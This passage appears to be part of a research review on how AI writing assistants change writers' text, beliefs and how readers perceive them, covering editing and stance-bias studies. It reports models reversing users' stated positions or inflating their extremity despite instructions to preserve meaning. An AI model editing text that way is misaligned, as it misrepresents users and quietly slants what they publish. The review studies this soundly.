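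The finding that AI users had trouble quoting their own essays is easier to believe, because people tend to remember words they produced better than words they only read. Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as unaided writers did, so having a tool isn't enough to cause the problem. The study didn't measure opinions, so it can't show that people who are less engaged in writing are easier to persuade.

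### Whose text, and whose idea

People can feel in control of the writing and still not feel that the text is theirs. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) calls perceived control over the process "agency" and personal investment in the result "ownership". *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whatever its legal status.

Research, mostly with ordinary assistants, has found fairly consistently that AI help reduces writers' sense of ownership over their text. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that people feel less ownership when they write less themselves or get help with ideas. Suggestions of whole sentences or paragraphs also reduce it (*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, 2024), and an AI that acts as the writer reduces it more than one that acts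 as an editor (*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, 2025).

In two studies with 30 and 96 participants, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text an AI had generated for them, yet did not publicly declare the AI's authorship. A low sense of ownership may often be accurate. Stanković and colleagues make this point about the ChatGPT users in the EEG study, who perhaps felt less ownership of their essays because they had written less of them.

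Ownership of ideas works differently, at least after some time. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people list short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used an ordinary chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where each idea and its wording had come from.

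| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

Participants chose between two answers, so 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. When they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs, and their average confidence was still 80 out of 100. They probably inferred the idea's source from the sentence on the screen, which sounded like them. Each participant handled 40 ideas on uncontroversial problems, and people may keep better track of a single argument about something they care about. Still, many participants in *Reactive Writers* described taking an idea from the assistant and writing it up in their own words.

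### Why beliefs might follow the text

Suggestions can change what people write without changing what they believe. Sometimes beliefs change too, and the evidence best supports a combination of two explanations: suggestions bring some considerations to mind more than others, and people then persuade themselves by elaborating on those considerations.

Good evidence supports the first of these, availability, as an explanation of the essays. One participant in *Reactive Writers* recalled thinking less and less about the benefits of social media as the critical suggestions came in. Williams-Ceci's biased scanning explanation applies the same effect to the survey answers. But availability alone may not explain why live suggestions moved opinions more than a fixed list of the assistant's arguments did.

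Self-persuasion could partly explain how suggestions change writers' beliefs. Arguments that people come up with or develop themselves tend to influence them more than arguments they hear from others, especially when they feel free to choose. One participant accepted a generic sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and wrote about their own experience. Whether such elaboration changes beliefs remains untested, because the log analysis in *Reactive Writers* covers the essays but not the writers' opinions. The same people also answered Jakesch and colleagues' survey, so researchers could check whether those who wrote more of their own words on suggested topics moved further towards the assistant's side. A positive result would be suggestive at best, since people who already agree with a point probably have more to say about it.

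Cognitive dissonance looks less promising as an explanation for why people's views would shift toward what they have written, because these participants mostly accepted sentences they agreed with or had no objection to. Self-perception, in which people infer their views from what they write, remains plausible because it doesn't require a conflict between their writing and their beliefs. It also implies that people who argue against the suggestions should move away from the assistant's side, a shift that an average across all users would hide.

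Research on ownership casts doubt on the idea that suggestions persuade people by coming to feel like their own. People feel less ownership of a text the more of it the assistant supplies, so if that idea were right, the heaviest users should be the hardest to persuade. Zindulka and colleagues also cite a brainstorming experiment by Guo and colleagues with chatbots that took a side. Participants' ideas reflected the chatbot's values even though using it reduced their feeling of ownership.

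Ownership might matter more later. People can discount an argument if they remember that it came from an assistant, but many seem to have forgotten after a week. Forgetting the source could help a shift in opinion last, but no one appears to have tracked both opinions and memory for sources in the same people.

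## What assistants change when asked only to edit

People who hand over a finished text have already decided what to say and how to say it, so an assistant that only edits should influence them less than one that suggests sentences as they type. Changes to a text are easier to check than changes to beliefs, because researchers can compare the original with the edited version. Most studies that make this comparison use ordinary assistants, and some tell the assistant to preserve the writer's meaning.

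### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) compares how people and AI revise the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece, received comments from a human expert, and revised the draft. These revisions are the baseline for how writers change their own drafts without AI.

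Abdulhai and colleagues then gave the first drafts to three ordinary models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. (They also ran a trial in which people wrote with a chatbot, but a lazy user can cause changes there that have nothing to do with editing.) They used five instructions, each with and without the expert's comments:

- revise the essay
- make a "minimal" edit
- revise for grammar
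- finish the essay from its first paragraph
- expand on its ideas

As expected, the last two changed the essays a lot, because they require new content. The first three are closer to what people mean by editing.

To compare vocabulary, Abdulhai and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in the two versions and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of frequencies. If P stands for the word frequencies in the original, Q for those in the edited version and M for the average of the two, then

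JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all words, of P × log(P/M). With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no words in common).

Suppose an assistant changes "Cars are safe" to "Vehicles are safe". Each word makes up a third of its sentence. "Are" and "safe" are equally frequent in both versions, so they add nothing. "Cars" has a frequency of 1/3 in the original and 1/6 in the average of the two versions, so it adds 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 1/3 to the first KL term. "Vehicles" adds the same to the second, and the JSD, which averages the two terms, is 1/3. Changing the original to "Cars are unsafe" also gives 1/3, because the JSD measures how much of the vocabulary changed, not whether the change matters.

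The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mildest of the three models, averaged 0.476 when it revised the essays with the expert's comments. Many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

The three models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90% when making general revisions, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues measured emotional language using a standard list of English words and their associated feelings. Positive words rose by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%. Their introduction overstates these increases as roughly a doubling.

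That result may not generalise. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had older, freely downloadable models improve essays from the same collection, along with other argumentative texts. On all the English texts, the tone became less positive, as measured by a sentiment classifier. The two findings are compatible, because a text can gain positive and negative words at once, but they are a reason to doubt that assistants always make arguments more positive. The models also shortened most of the longer texts, and the strongest model mainly merged existing sentences, seldom adding or deleting a whole one.

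### Did the meaning change?

In one of the essays, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's assessment and removed the "perhaps", but kept the statement that America isn't ready, which no longer follows. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

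To measure changes in meaning across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues used sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates. Developers train the model to give texts with similar content similar coordinates, so the distance between two versions of an essay roughly shows how much the content changed. To plot the results, the researchers reduced the coordinates to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most. In these plots, the students' revisions move short distances in many directions. The models' revisions move further, mostly in the same direction, and end up in an area with no human essays.

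Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that assistants alter a text's meaning even when asked for minimal or grammatical edits. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, according to their appendix, the "minimal" instruction was actually "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Claude Haiku changed more vocabulary in response to it (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.57) than when told simply to revise the essay.

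Asking for grammar edits is a fairer test, and these edits shifted the essays much less. With one embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted them by 0.039 and 0.051, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the same two models' "minimal" edits. With another embedding model, the shift from grammar edits was 0.010 to 0.013, but it rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini when they also had the expert's comments. Those comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar, and some of the extra shift probably came from the models following the expert's suggestions.

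Embedding distance is also a poor stand-in for meaning. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested 300 personal stories with one of the same embedding models and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The edited stories had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 to their originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and random pairs of stories score 0.22. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the content had survived. Neither conclusion follows from embeddings alone, because they mix topic, tone and wording. "Self-driving cars are safe" and "self-driving cars are not safe" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings will usually be close together. A chatty paragraph and its formal paraphrase may be further apart, even though they make the same point.

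### What a request for light editing achieves

Van Nuenen's experiment used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are stronger than the models that edited the student essays. Van Nuenen asked them to improve each story while preserving its meaning, and measured 13 features of style. All three models changed each feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while the share of stories containing at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models simply to "rewrite" the stories had much the same effect.

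Asking the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" made the average change 32% smaller, but most features still shifted in the same direction. This request worked better on features the models tend to add, such as emotional words, than on those they tend to remove, such as first-person pronouns.

Some of these changes seem to go beyond style. After editing, the stories contained fewer connecting words such as "because" and more phrases like "looking back". A narrator who had been explaining events while in the middle of them became one who had already made sense of them. The high similarity scores did not reflect this change.

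Research on grammar correction has a name for the underlying habit, overcorrection, which means changing text that wasn't wrong. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including leading ones from early 2026, on sentences that human annotators had already corrected. When they told the models simply to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, precision was often below 45%, so more than half of the models' changes didn't match a correction the annotators had made. (Some of those may have been reasonable alternatives.)

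More explicit instructions help. Karpo and Chernodub added an instruction to make minimal edits and not rewrite or paraphrase. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this raised precision from 45% to 56%, but the share of real errors it fixed dropped from 47% to 28%. A longer, carefully tuned prompt brought Gemini 3.1 Pro almost level with the best single model trained specifically for the task. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes having the model correct the text several times and keeping only the edits that recur, which requires no retraining.

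Few users will write a prompt like that, so the difference between a light correction and an unrestricted one matters in practice. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey, reports that Uluslu and colleagues measured this difference with 450 essays by learners of English from nine language backgrounds. A classifier identified the writer's first language in 88.9% of the original essays, 85.1% after people had made minimal corrections, 64.9% after a language model had corrected the grammar without further restrictions, and 28.7% after it had paraphrased them. Asking a model to fix the grammar can thus remove much of what marks a text as a particular person's, even if the argument stays the same.

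### Which side the edits favour

An assistant can rewrite every sentence without changing the balance of opinion in a text, so researchers have to score the position the text expresses to detect directional bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for nine ordinary models and 13 contested topics. Eight of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

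The texts came from two existing collections in which people had labelled each item as for or against something. The models were asked to improve short Twitter posts from the first collection, which covered abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. From the second, they were asked to turn single-sentence arguments into posts on eight topics, including abortion, the death penalty and gun control. For both tasks, the models had a standing instruction to make posts "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

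For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues scored texts with five classifiers, each built on a different embedding model. A classifier compares a new text with the average of the posts labelled in favour and the average of those labelled against. The closer the text is to the in-favour average, the nearer its score is to 1.

In one example, a feminist posted sarcastically that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B changed this to "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and followed it with a line about being "unapologetically beautiful", which raised the post's score from 0.704 to 0.965. The bias of the edit is the new score minus the old one, +0.261. If the same model also moved an anti-feminist post from 0.30 to 0.04, a bias of −0.26, the two would almost cancel out, and the model would only be making both posts more emphatic.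 If it instead moved that post from 0.30 to 0.40, the two edits would average about +0.18, a bias towards feminism.

Tsirtsis and colleagues collected fifteen edits of each post, five for each of three requests: to improve it, to polish it and to make it "more engaging", which arguably goes beyond editing. They then estimated each model's average bias on each topic, allowing for differences between posts and requests. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had a statistically significant bias on every topic in the Twitter collection. The bias was towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. Results for the other models were broadly similar, though in a few cases the bias wasn't significant.

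These averages leave out edits that took a post to the other side altogether, since few people would publish something that contradicts them. Such reversals were common in some models, and lopsided:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
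| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

If the figures are right, Gemma turned most anti-feminist posts into feminist ones despite the instruction to keep their meaning.

A model's stated opinions only moderately predict the bias in its edits (r = 0.41), and on atheism the two lean in opposite directions. Differences in stated opinion account for about a sixth of the variation in editing bias (r² ≈ 0.17). A developer who tested only a model's stated opinions on contested topics would therefore miss much of the bias in how it edits other people's posts.

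### Stance or style?

The worked example also shows a problem with the scoring. Both versions of the post are feminist, and the edited one is not obviously more so. The edit turned a sarcastic remark into a sincere declaration, which a classifier can recognise more easily. In another post, the writer asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop emailing but promised to vote for her anyway. Qwen3 32B's edit kept almost exactly the same meaning and made the tone more cheerful, and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984.

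If the anti-feminist posts in the collection are cruder than the feminist ones, a classifier may partly learn to treat politeness as support for feminism. Any assistant that tidies up language will then appear to favour feminism. Greater clarity alone would not create an overall bias, because it would move the scores of posts on both sides towards the extremes. The classifiers correctly classified 87% of the Twitter posts overall and 82% of those on feminism, the lowest figure of the six topics.

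The bias shifted predictably when Tsirtsis and colleagues slanted the assistant towards conservative or liberal views, which is good evidence that stance affects the scores. The shift doesn't rule out that style affects them too, and the researchers suggest repeating the analysis with human readers.

Some reversals are clear without a classifier, though. One post mocked worries about melting ice with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B kept the word "alarming", dropped the sarcasm and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction". Llama 3.1 8B changed "#AbortionIsMurder" into a tribute to a strong woman with the hashtag "#ProChoice". The bias therefore probably does run in the reported direction on the topics with the most lopsided reversals, but its size is much less certain.

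The choice of models also limits the findings. Three inexpensive models edited the student essays, and the open-weight models that edited the posts have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma did, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. On feminism, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version reversed fewer opposing posts than its smaller version (42% against 52%), while Qwen's larger version reversed more than its smaller one (36% against 30%). Van Nuenen's results suggest that stronger models still change style, but whether they also show directional bias is an open question. The results for small models matter in any case, because operators have a reason to use cheap models for a feature that millions of people may use.

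### Where the changes might come from

Assistants' general tendency to polish prose may come from their training. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes overcorrection to pre-training, which rewards probable next words, and to later training to follow instructions. Both favour fluent text, and an awkward but correct sentence is improbable. Van Nuenen found that the edited stories were more predictable than the originals to another language model, GPT-2, which gives this explanation some support.

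Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that preference training explains the remaining changes. A model trained to please raters in general, without learning what a particular user wants, may settle on whatever convinces most people. This could be why it adds both emotional and analytical language. The researchers didn't test this explanation. A direct test would compare how one model edits the same texts before and after preference training.

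The direction of the bias is harder to explain. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention overlapping training texts as an explanation. These could produce a political lean, but a political lean should not favour both Clinton and Trump, as Gemma's edits did. Another possible explanation, which nobody appears to have tested, is that editing makes posts warmer and more affirming, whatever their topic. This would help the "in favour" side on most topics. It would also explain the result for atheism, because several of the posts labelled as against atheism express faith, while some of those in favour mock religion. One post in favour denied that Jesus was real, and Gemma's version said that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us".

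Warmth might also explain why Gemma turned 22% of the arguments for the death penalty into posts against it but almost never did the reverse. Warmth explains the lean towards gun control less well, so politics may still play a part. The post about melting ice suggests that some reversals happened because a small model failed to recognize a joke.

### Training a model to edit more like a person

If training causes the problem, different training might reduce it. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with abusive, unserious or hard-to-follow arguments from online debates. People usually edit such texts with self-contained changes that preserve the meaning. Language models often make several changes to a sentence that depend on one another, so a writer who accepts only some of them may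 end up with broken grammar.

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to propose separate edits that a writer could accept or reject one by one. Each edit had to pass three tests, which they derived mainly from a collection of about 170,000 human edits:

1. The sentence stays close to the original, as measured by embeddings.
2. The edit doesn't make the sentence less fluent when applied on its own.
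3. The pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles what human editors do.

The training program had the model propose several sets of edits for the same argument and scored each set. A set scored higher if more of its edits passed all three tests and if the edited argument was more appropriate for a discussion. The program then adjusted the model to make higher-scoring sets more likely.

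Training raised the share of edits that passed all three tests from 54% to 67%, compared with 62% for GPT-5 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 without special training. When Ziegenbein and colleagues rewarded only appropriateness, the share fell to 32%. But that version made 90% of the arguments appropriate in one round of editing, compared with 42% for the more restrained model. Human raters scored the restrained model's edits slightly higher than the untrained Llama's, but only the difference in fluency was statistically significant. Because the first test relies on embeddings, an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning by adding "not" could still pass it.

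Small edits can also add up. Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the model's output back into it for 11 rounds. Edits in later rounds stayed almost as close to the sentences they changed as those in the first round, but the argument as a whole drifted well away from the original. A writer who clicks "improve" several times and approves every change could end up with an argument they wouldn't have made.

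Three raters then compared four edited versions of each of 100 arguments for overall quality, and ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time. If raters in preference training have similar tastes, they will reward drift. But these raters hadn't written the arguments, and the people who had might have ranked the versions differently.

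## Trials of what people express with ordinary assistants

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Paul Röttger and three colleagues, reports five studies with ordinary assistants. Writers and outside readers judged AI-assisted text, which made people seem more opinionated, more competent and better off than their own writing did. When asked, writers disliked some of these changes, but they still mostly chose the AI text.

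### What readers inferred about the writers

In the main study, conducted in June and July 2025, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. The propositions were based on issues that people had raised in real conversations with chatbots. *IssueBench* (2025), an earlier project on bias in AI writing that Röttger also worked on, had collected these issues. The pool had equal numbers of propositions that clearly aligned with left-wing and right-wing views.

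Writers stated each opinion three times: as a number from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), as two or more bullet points giving their key reasons, and as a paragraph of at least 100 words. An assistant then wrote a paragraph from just one of these. If it received the number or the bullet points, it wrote 100 to 150 words. If it received the paragraph, it rewrote or improved the text without changing the length. The assistants were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and each writer worked with all three.

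A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 questions about the writer's opinion, personality, emotions and background, and about the quality of the writing. About ten readers rated each paragraph, without being told who had written it or that AI might be involved.

Readers judged people who wrote with AI help to be more extreme in their opinions, by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also judged them more confident and less open to changing their minds. They found the AI paragraphs clearer and more relevant, and thought the writers were more knowledgeable and in a more positive mood. They were also more likely to picture the writers as white, highly educated and well-off, presumably because they associate polished prose with those groups.

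Each writer's AI paragraph is compared with the same person's own paragraph on the same proposition, so differences between people who like AI and people who don't can't explain the result. The three AI models produced similar distortions, which changed little when Röttger and colleagues left out the paragraphs that writers had edited. The statistical models allowed for differences between readers but not between writers or propositions, because the fuller models didn't run reliably. The published margins of error may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

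The effect on extremity was largest when the assistant worked from bullet points, probably because a list of reasons for an opinion leaves out how strongly the person holds it. Someone who is 60% in favour of mandatory vaccination and someone who is 95% in favour could write the same two bullets. The assistant has to fill in the missing strength, and it seems to make the opinion a strong one.

### Objecting to the changes and accepting the text

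Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how they would feel about AI changing how they came across. Writers were most willing to have AI make their text seem clearer and more relevant, and least willing to have it make them seem more extreme or less open-minded. About 69% objected to seeming more extreme, and about 45% objected to seeming more moderate.

The instructions told the same writers to edit the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, but they made any changes in only 23% of cases. When asked which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI version 63% of the time.

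A follow-up with 669 new writers tested whether people preferred the AI text because they hadn't noticed its distortions. Writers still preferred it when disclaimers told them about the distortions. The disclaimers were pop-ups that writers had to acknowledge before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One mentioned the welcome effects (clearer, more relevant), another the unwelcome ones (more extreme, less open-minded), and a third all four. A control group saw no disclaimer.

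Each group had only 154 to 185 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. The disclaimers also described what AI does on average, so a writer could believe them and still think a particular paragraph was fine. For many paragraphs that would be true, since an average change of 4.5 points is compatible with many texts barely changing. General warnings about the slanted assistants in the belief experiments made no difference either.

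### Two attempts at a more faithful assistant

If writers don't correct the text, the assistant might. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the effect on extremity, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They used only bullet points as input, the condition in which the effect was worst.

The researchers also tried a simpler way to reduce the distortion. They added 113 words to the assistant's instructions, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the assistant should not distort the writer's position. The effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). One likely reason is that the added instructions didn't include how strongly each writer felt.

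The other way, reranking, has the assistant write several candidate paragraphs and picks the one that should distort least. It relies on two models trained on the readers' ratings from the main study:

1. One predicts where readers will place the writer of a given paragraph on the 0 to 100 scale. Call this prediction P.
2. The other reads the writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. Call this B.
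3. The assistant produces two sets of five candidates. For each, the software calculates how much further from the middle of the scale the candidate is than the writer's own text would have been:

δ = |P − 50| − |B − 50|

4. The software multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate is too extreme and by 0.448 if it is too moderate, then picks the candidate with the lowest result.

The two weights come from the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would have placed them at 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate at 82 is 12 points too extreme and scores 8.3. A candidate at 55 is 15 points too moderate and scores 6.7, so it beats the first although it is further off. A candidate at 74 scores 2.8 and wins. (A candidate at 30 would get a perfect score of zero, because the formula ignores which side of the middle a text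 is on. The writer's bullet points should make such a candidate rare.)

Reranking reduced the distortion in extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. That is good, given that the two models' predictions were off by about 6 and 9 points on average. Errors of that size matter less across hundreds of paragraphs than for one writer, who might still get a paragraph that overstates their view.

Writers liked the more faithful paragraphs less. They strictly preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without any intervention. Reranking also shrank some effects that writers welcomed. It reduced the boost to how confident they seemed by 27.3%, to clarity by 26.9% and to how knowledgeable they seemed by 16.7%.

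The more closely readers associated a trait with extremity, the more reranking reduced it. Readers who thought a writer was extreme also tended to think the writer was confident (r = 0.60) and clear (r = 0.52). Röttger and colleagues conclude that the welcome and unwelcome effects are hard to separate. If so, developers have little incentive to fix the problem, because people less often choose the version that represents them more accurately.

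It is less certain whether readers will always see confident writing as more extreme. Reranking can only choose from what the assistant has already written, so if none of the ten candidates is both moderate and confident, choosing for one quality means losing the other. A person can write clearly and confidently that they are torn on an issue. Training a model to do the same, or having skilled human editors try it, would show whether readers can't see confidence without extremity or whether current assistants seldom write text that is both confident and moderate.

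### What the distortions do to readers

Seeming more extreme on a survey might not matter much if readers didn't act on it, so two further studies looked at what readers do. For both, Röttger and colleagues took pairs of paragraphs from the main study, one by the writer and one by an assistant working from the writer's bullet points. They dropped the pairs in which the writer had preferred their own text, then kept the 200 pairs with the largest differences in reader ratings and the 200 with the smallest.

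To measure trust, the researchers had 802 readers play a game for small sums of money. In each round, the reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much to pass to its author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and choose how much to return. They actually paid everyone back one and a half times what they had passed on, so passing on all 20p would have earned a reader the most. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked 7,996 other readers for their views on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each reader also saw one paragraph on an unrelated subject, such as lighthouses, to show how much answers shift without a relevant paragraph.

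When distortion was high, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more and found the AI paragraphs more persuasive. So an ordinary assistant can affect the opinions held by people who never used it. But these shifts may largely cancel out across supporters and opponents, unless the assistant favors one side or one side uses it more.

The studies can't establish that readers reward distortion itself, because the researchers didn't assign paragraphs to high or low distortion. The measure of distortion averaged the changes on 20 scales, which included clarity, relevance and knowledge as well as extremity. A writer with a muddled paragraph gains most from an assistant on all of these, so that paragraph would probably end up in the high-distortion group. Readers may have trusted and believed the AI version because it was much better written. To isolate the effect of extremity, researchers would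 have to vary it while keeping the quality of the writing constant.

### Essays about money and happiness

A smaller trial suggests the opposite. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use an ordinary chatbot however they liked.

Many of those 55 people hardly used the chatbot, so Abdulhai and colleagues split the group in two. People who ignored it, or used it only to look things up or get advice, counted as "LLM-influenced", and those who relied on it to write the essay counted as heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral.

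Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to be neutral than those of people without AI. This relative increase and the test statistic (t = 2.44, with 69 degrees of freedom) together imply that roughly 42% of essays written without AI were neutral, compared with 71% of heavy users' essays. The comparison covers only 71 people, which implies about 26 heavy users, so the true difference could plausibly be between about 5 and 53 percentage points.

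A bigger problem is that participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot but chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness have more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and they would probably have written more neutral essays without one. The researchers sorted people into groups before running their analyses, which prevented them from picking the split that gave the best result. But they sorted partly by reading the finished essays, so each essay helped determine which group its writer was in.

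Only a comparison of everyone who had access with everyone who didn't keeps the benefit of random assignment. If the 29 lighter users wrote neutral essays at the same rate as the control group, about 56% of all essays in the access group were neutral, compared with 42% in the control group. A trial with 100 people would often produce a gap of that size by chance. If self-selection explained everything, access would make no difference overall, and only about one in six of the lighter users' essays would be neutral. That seems low, but it's possible with 29 people.

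Still, the chatbot's replies make a real effect plausible. One participant asked it how money leads to happiness, which assumes that it does. The reply began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and ended by listing other things that matter. The participant used the reply only as a source of arguments and wrote that money can certainly lead to happiness, but someone who pasted it into their essay would have submitted a neutral text.

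### More neutral or more extreme

At face value, one study shows that ordinary assistants make people's writing more neutral, and the other shows that they make writers look more extreme. But the studies differ in almost every way that could affect their results.

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Specific policy proposals | One open question |
| Text | A paragraph | An essay |
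| What the assistant received | The writer's rating, reasons or own paragraph | Whatever the participant typed |
| Whose assisted text counted | Every writer's | That of people who chose to rely on the chatbot |
| Measure | Readers' ratings of the writer | GPT-4o's label for the essay |

The most promising explanation is that the assistants received different inputs. In the British study, the assistant always received some statement of the writer's opinion. In the American one, participants could paste in the essay question without stating an opinion. An assistant may argue for an opinion it is given but survey both sides when given only a question.

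Two studies without human participants support this. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six ordinary models write Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals before the country's 2026 election. When the request stated no position, ChatGPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found that models produced more polarised text when asked for help with writing than when asked for information or in conversations about opinions. Chalkidis takes this as a sign that the models follow the side the user has stated.

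However, assistants are often not neutral. Grok and DeepSeek took sides more often than ChatGPT in the Swedish tests. In *IssueBench*, which used requests that stated no position, every model settled on one kind of answer for at least 70% of issues. Both studies rely on fill-in-the-blank prompts, which Chalkidis found can make a model look more one-sided than realistic prompts do. ChatGPT's neutral count may therefore be too low.

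So a heavy user's essay could be neutral or one-sided depending on which chatbot they used. But the choice of model can't explain the greater extremity in the British study, because all three models there showed it, including the one used in ChatGPT.

The topics probably contribute too. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether money leads to happiness, and around four in ten people gave something like it without any help. But it is an odd answer to whether the UK should make a vaccine mandatory, especially in a paragraph meant to explain your own opinion.

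The measures could disagree about the same text. GPT-4o might label an essay "neutral" if it weighs both sides and then gently favors one, while readers place its writer clearly on that side. Clearer writing may also have raised the extremity ratings. Readers who can't tell what a paragraph is arguing will tend to place its writer near the middle of the scale. If an assistant states the same opinion plainly, the ratings become more extreme even though the opinion hasn't changed.

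The existing data can't separate these explanations, because subject, input, measure and self-selection all differed between the trials. The data do rule out the claims that ordinary assistants make everyone more extreme or make everyone more neutral. The most likely explanation is that assistants amplify a position when the input contains one and hedge when it doesn't, but self-selection could explain much or all of the increase in neutral essays.

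A single experiment could settle most of this. It would first ask people how strongly they agree with a set of statements, some about policy and some as open as the one about money, and it would need plenty of people near the middle of the scale. It would then assign each person at random to write alone or to use an assistant that receives:

- only the question
- the writer's reasons
- the reasons and a rating of how strongly the writer agrees
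- the writer's full draft

Participants with an assistant would all have to start from its text, so they could not self-select into heavy use. Blinded readers would rate the writers, and separate judges would label every text as for, against or neutral.

If the difference comes from the input, the same assistant should produce neutral texts from the bare question and more extreme ones from the reasons, on the same subjects. Adding the rating should then remove much of the added extremity. If the difference comes from the measures, the two sets of scores would disagree about identical texts. If self-selection produced the result on money and happiness, the increase in neutral essays would disappear. About 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in neutral texts from 42% to 56%.

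### If writers prefer the assisted version

One could object that the AI paragraphs state the writers' opinions better than the writers managed to themselves. The writers saw both versions and mostly preferred the assistant's for explaining their opinion to someone. They could have edited it but usually saw no need. On this view, it makes little sense to treat their own hurried paragraph as the standard and call every departure from it distortion. A good human editor also makes people sound clearer and more confident than they would on their own.

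An assistant can improve a text by changing what the person would have written alone. Many people can't put their views into words as well as they would like, and an assistant may remove that disadvantage.

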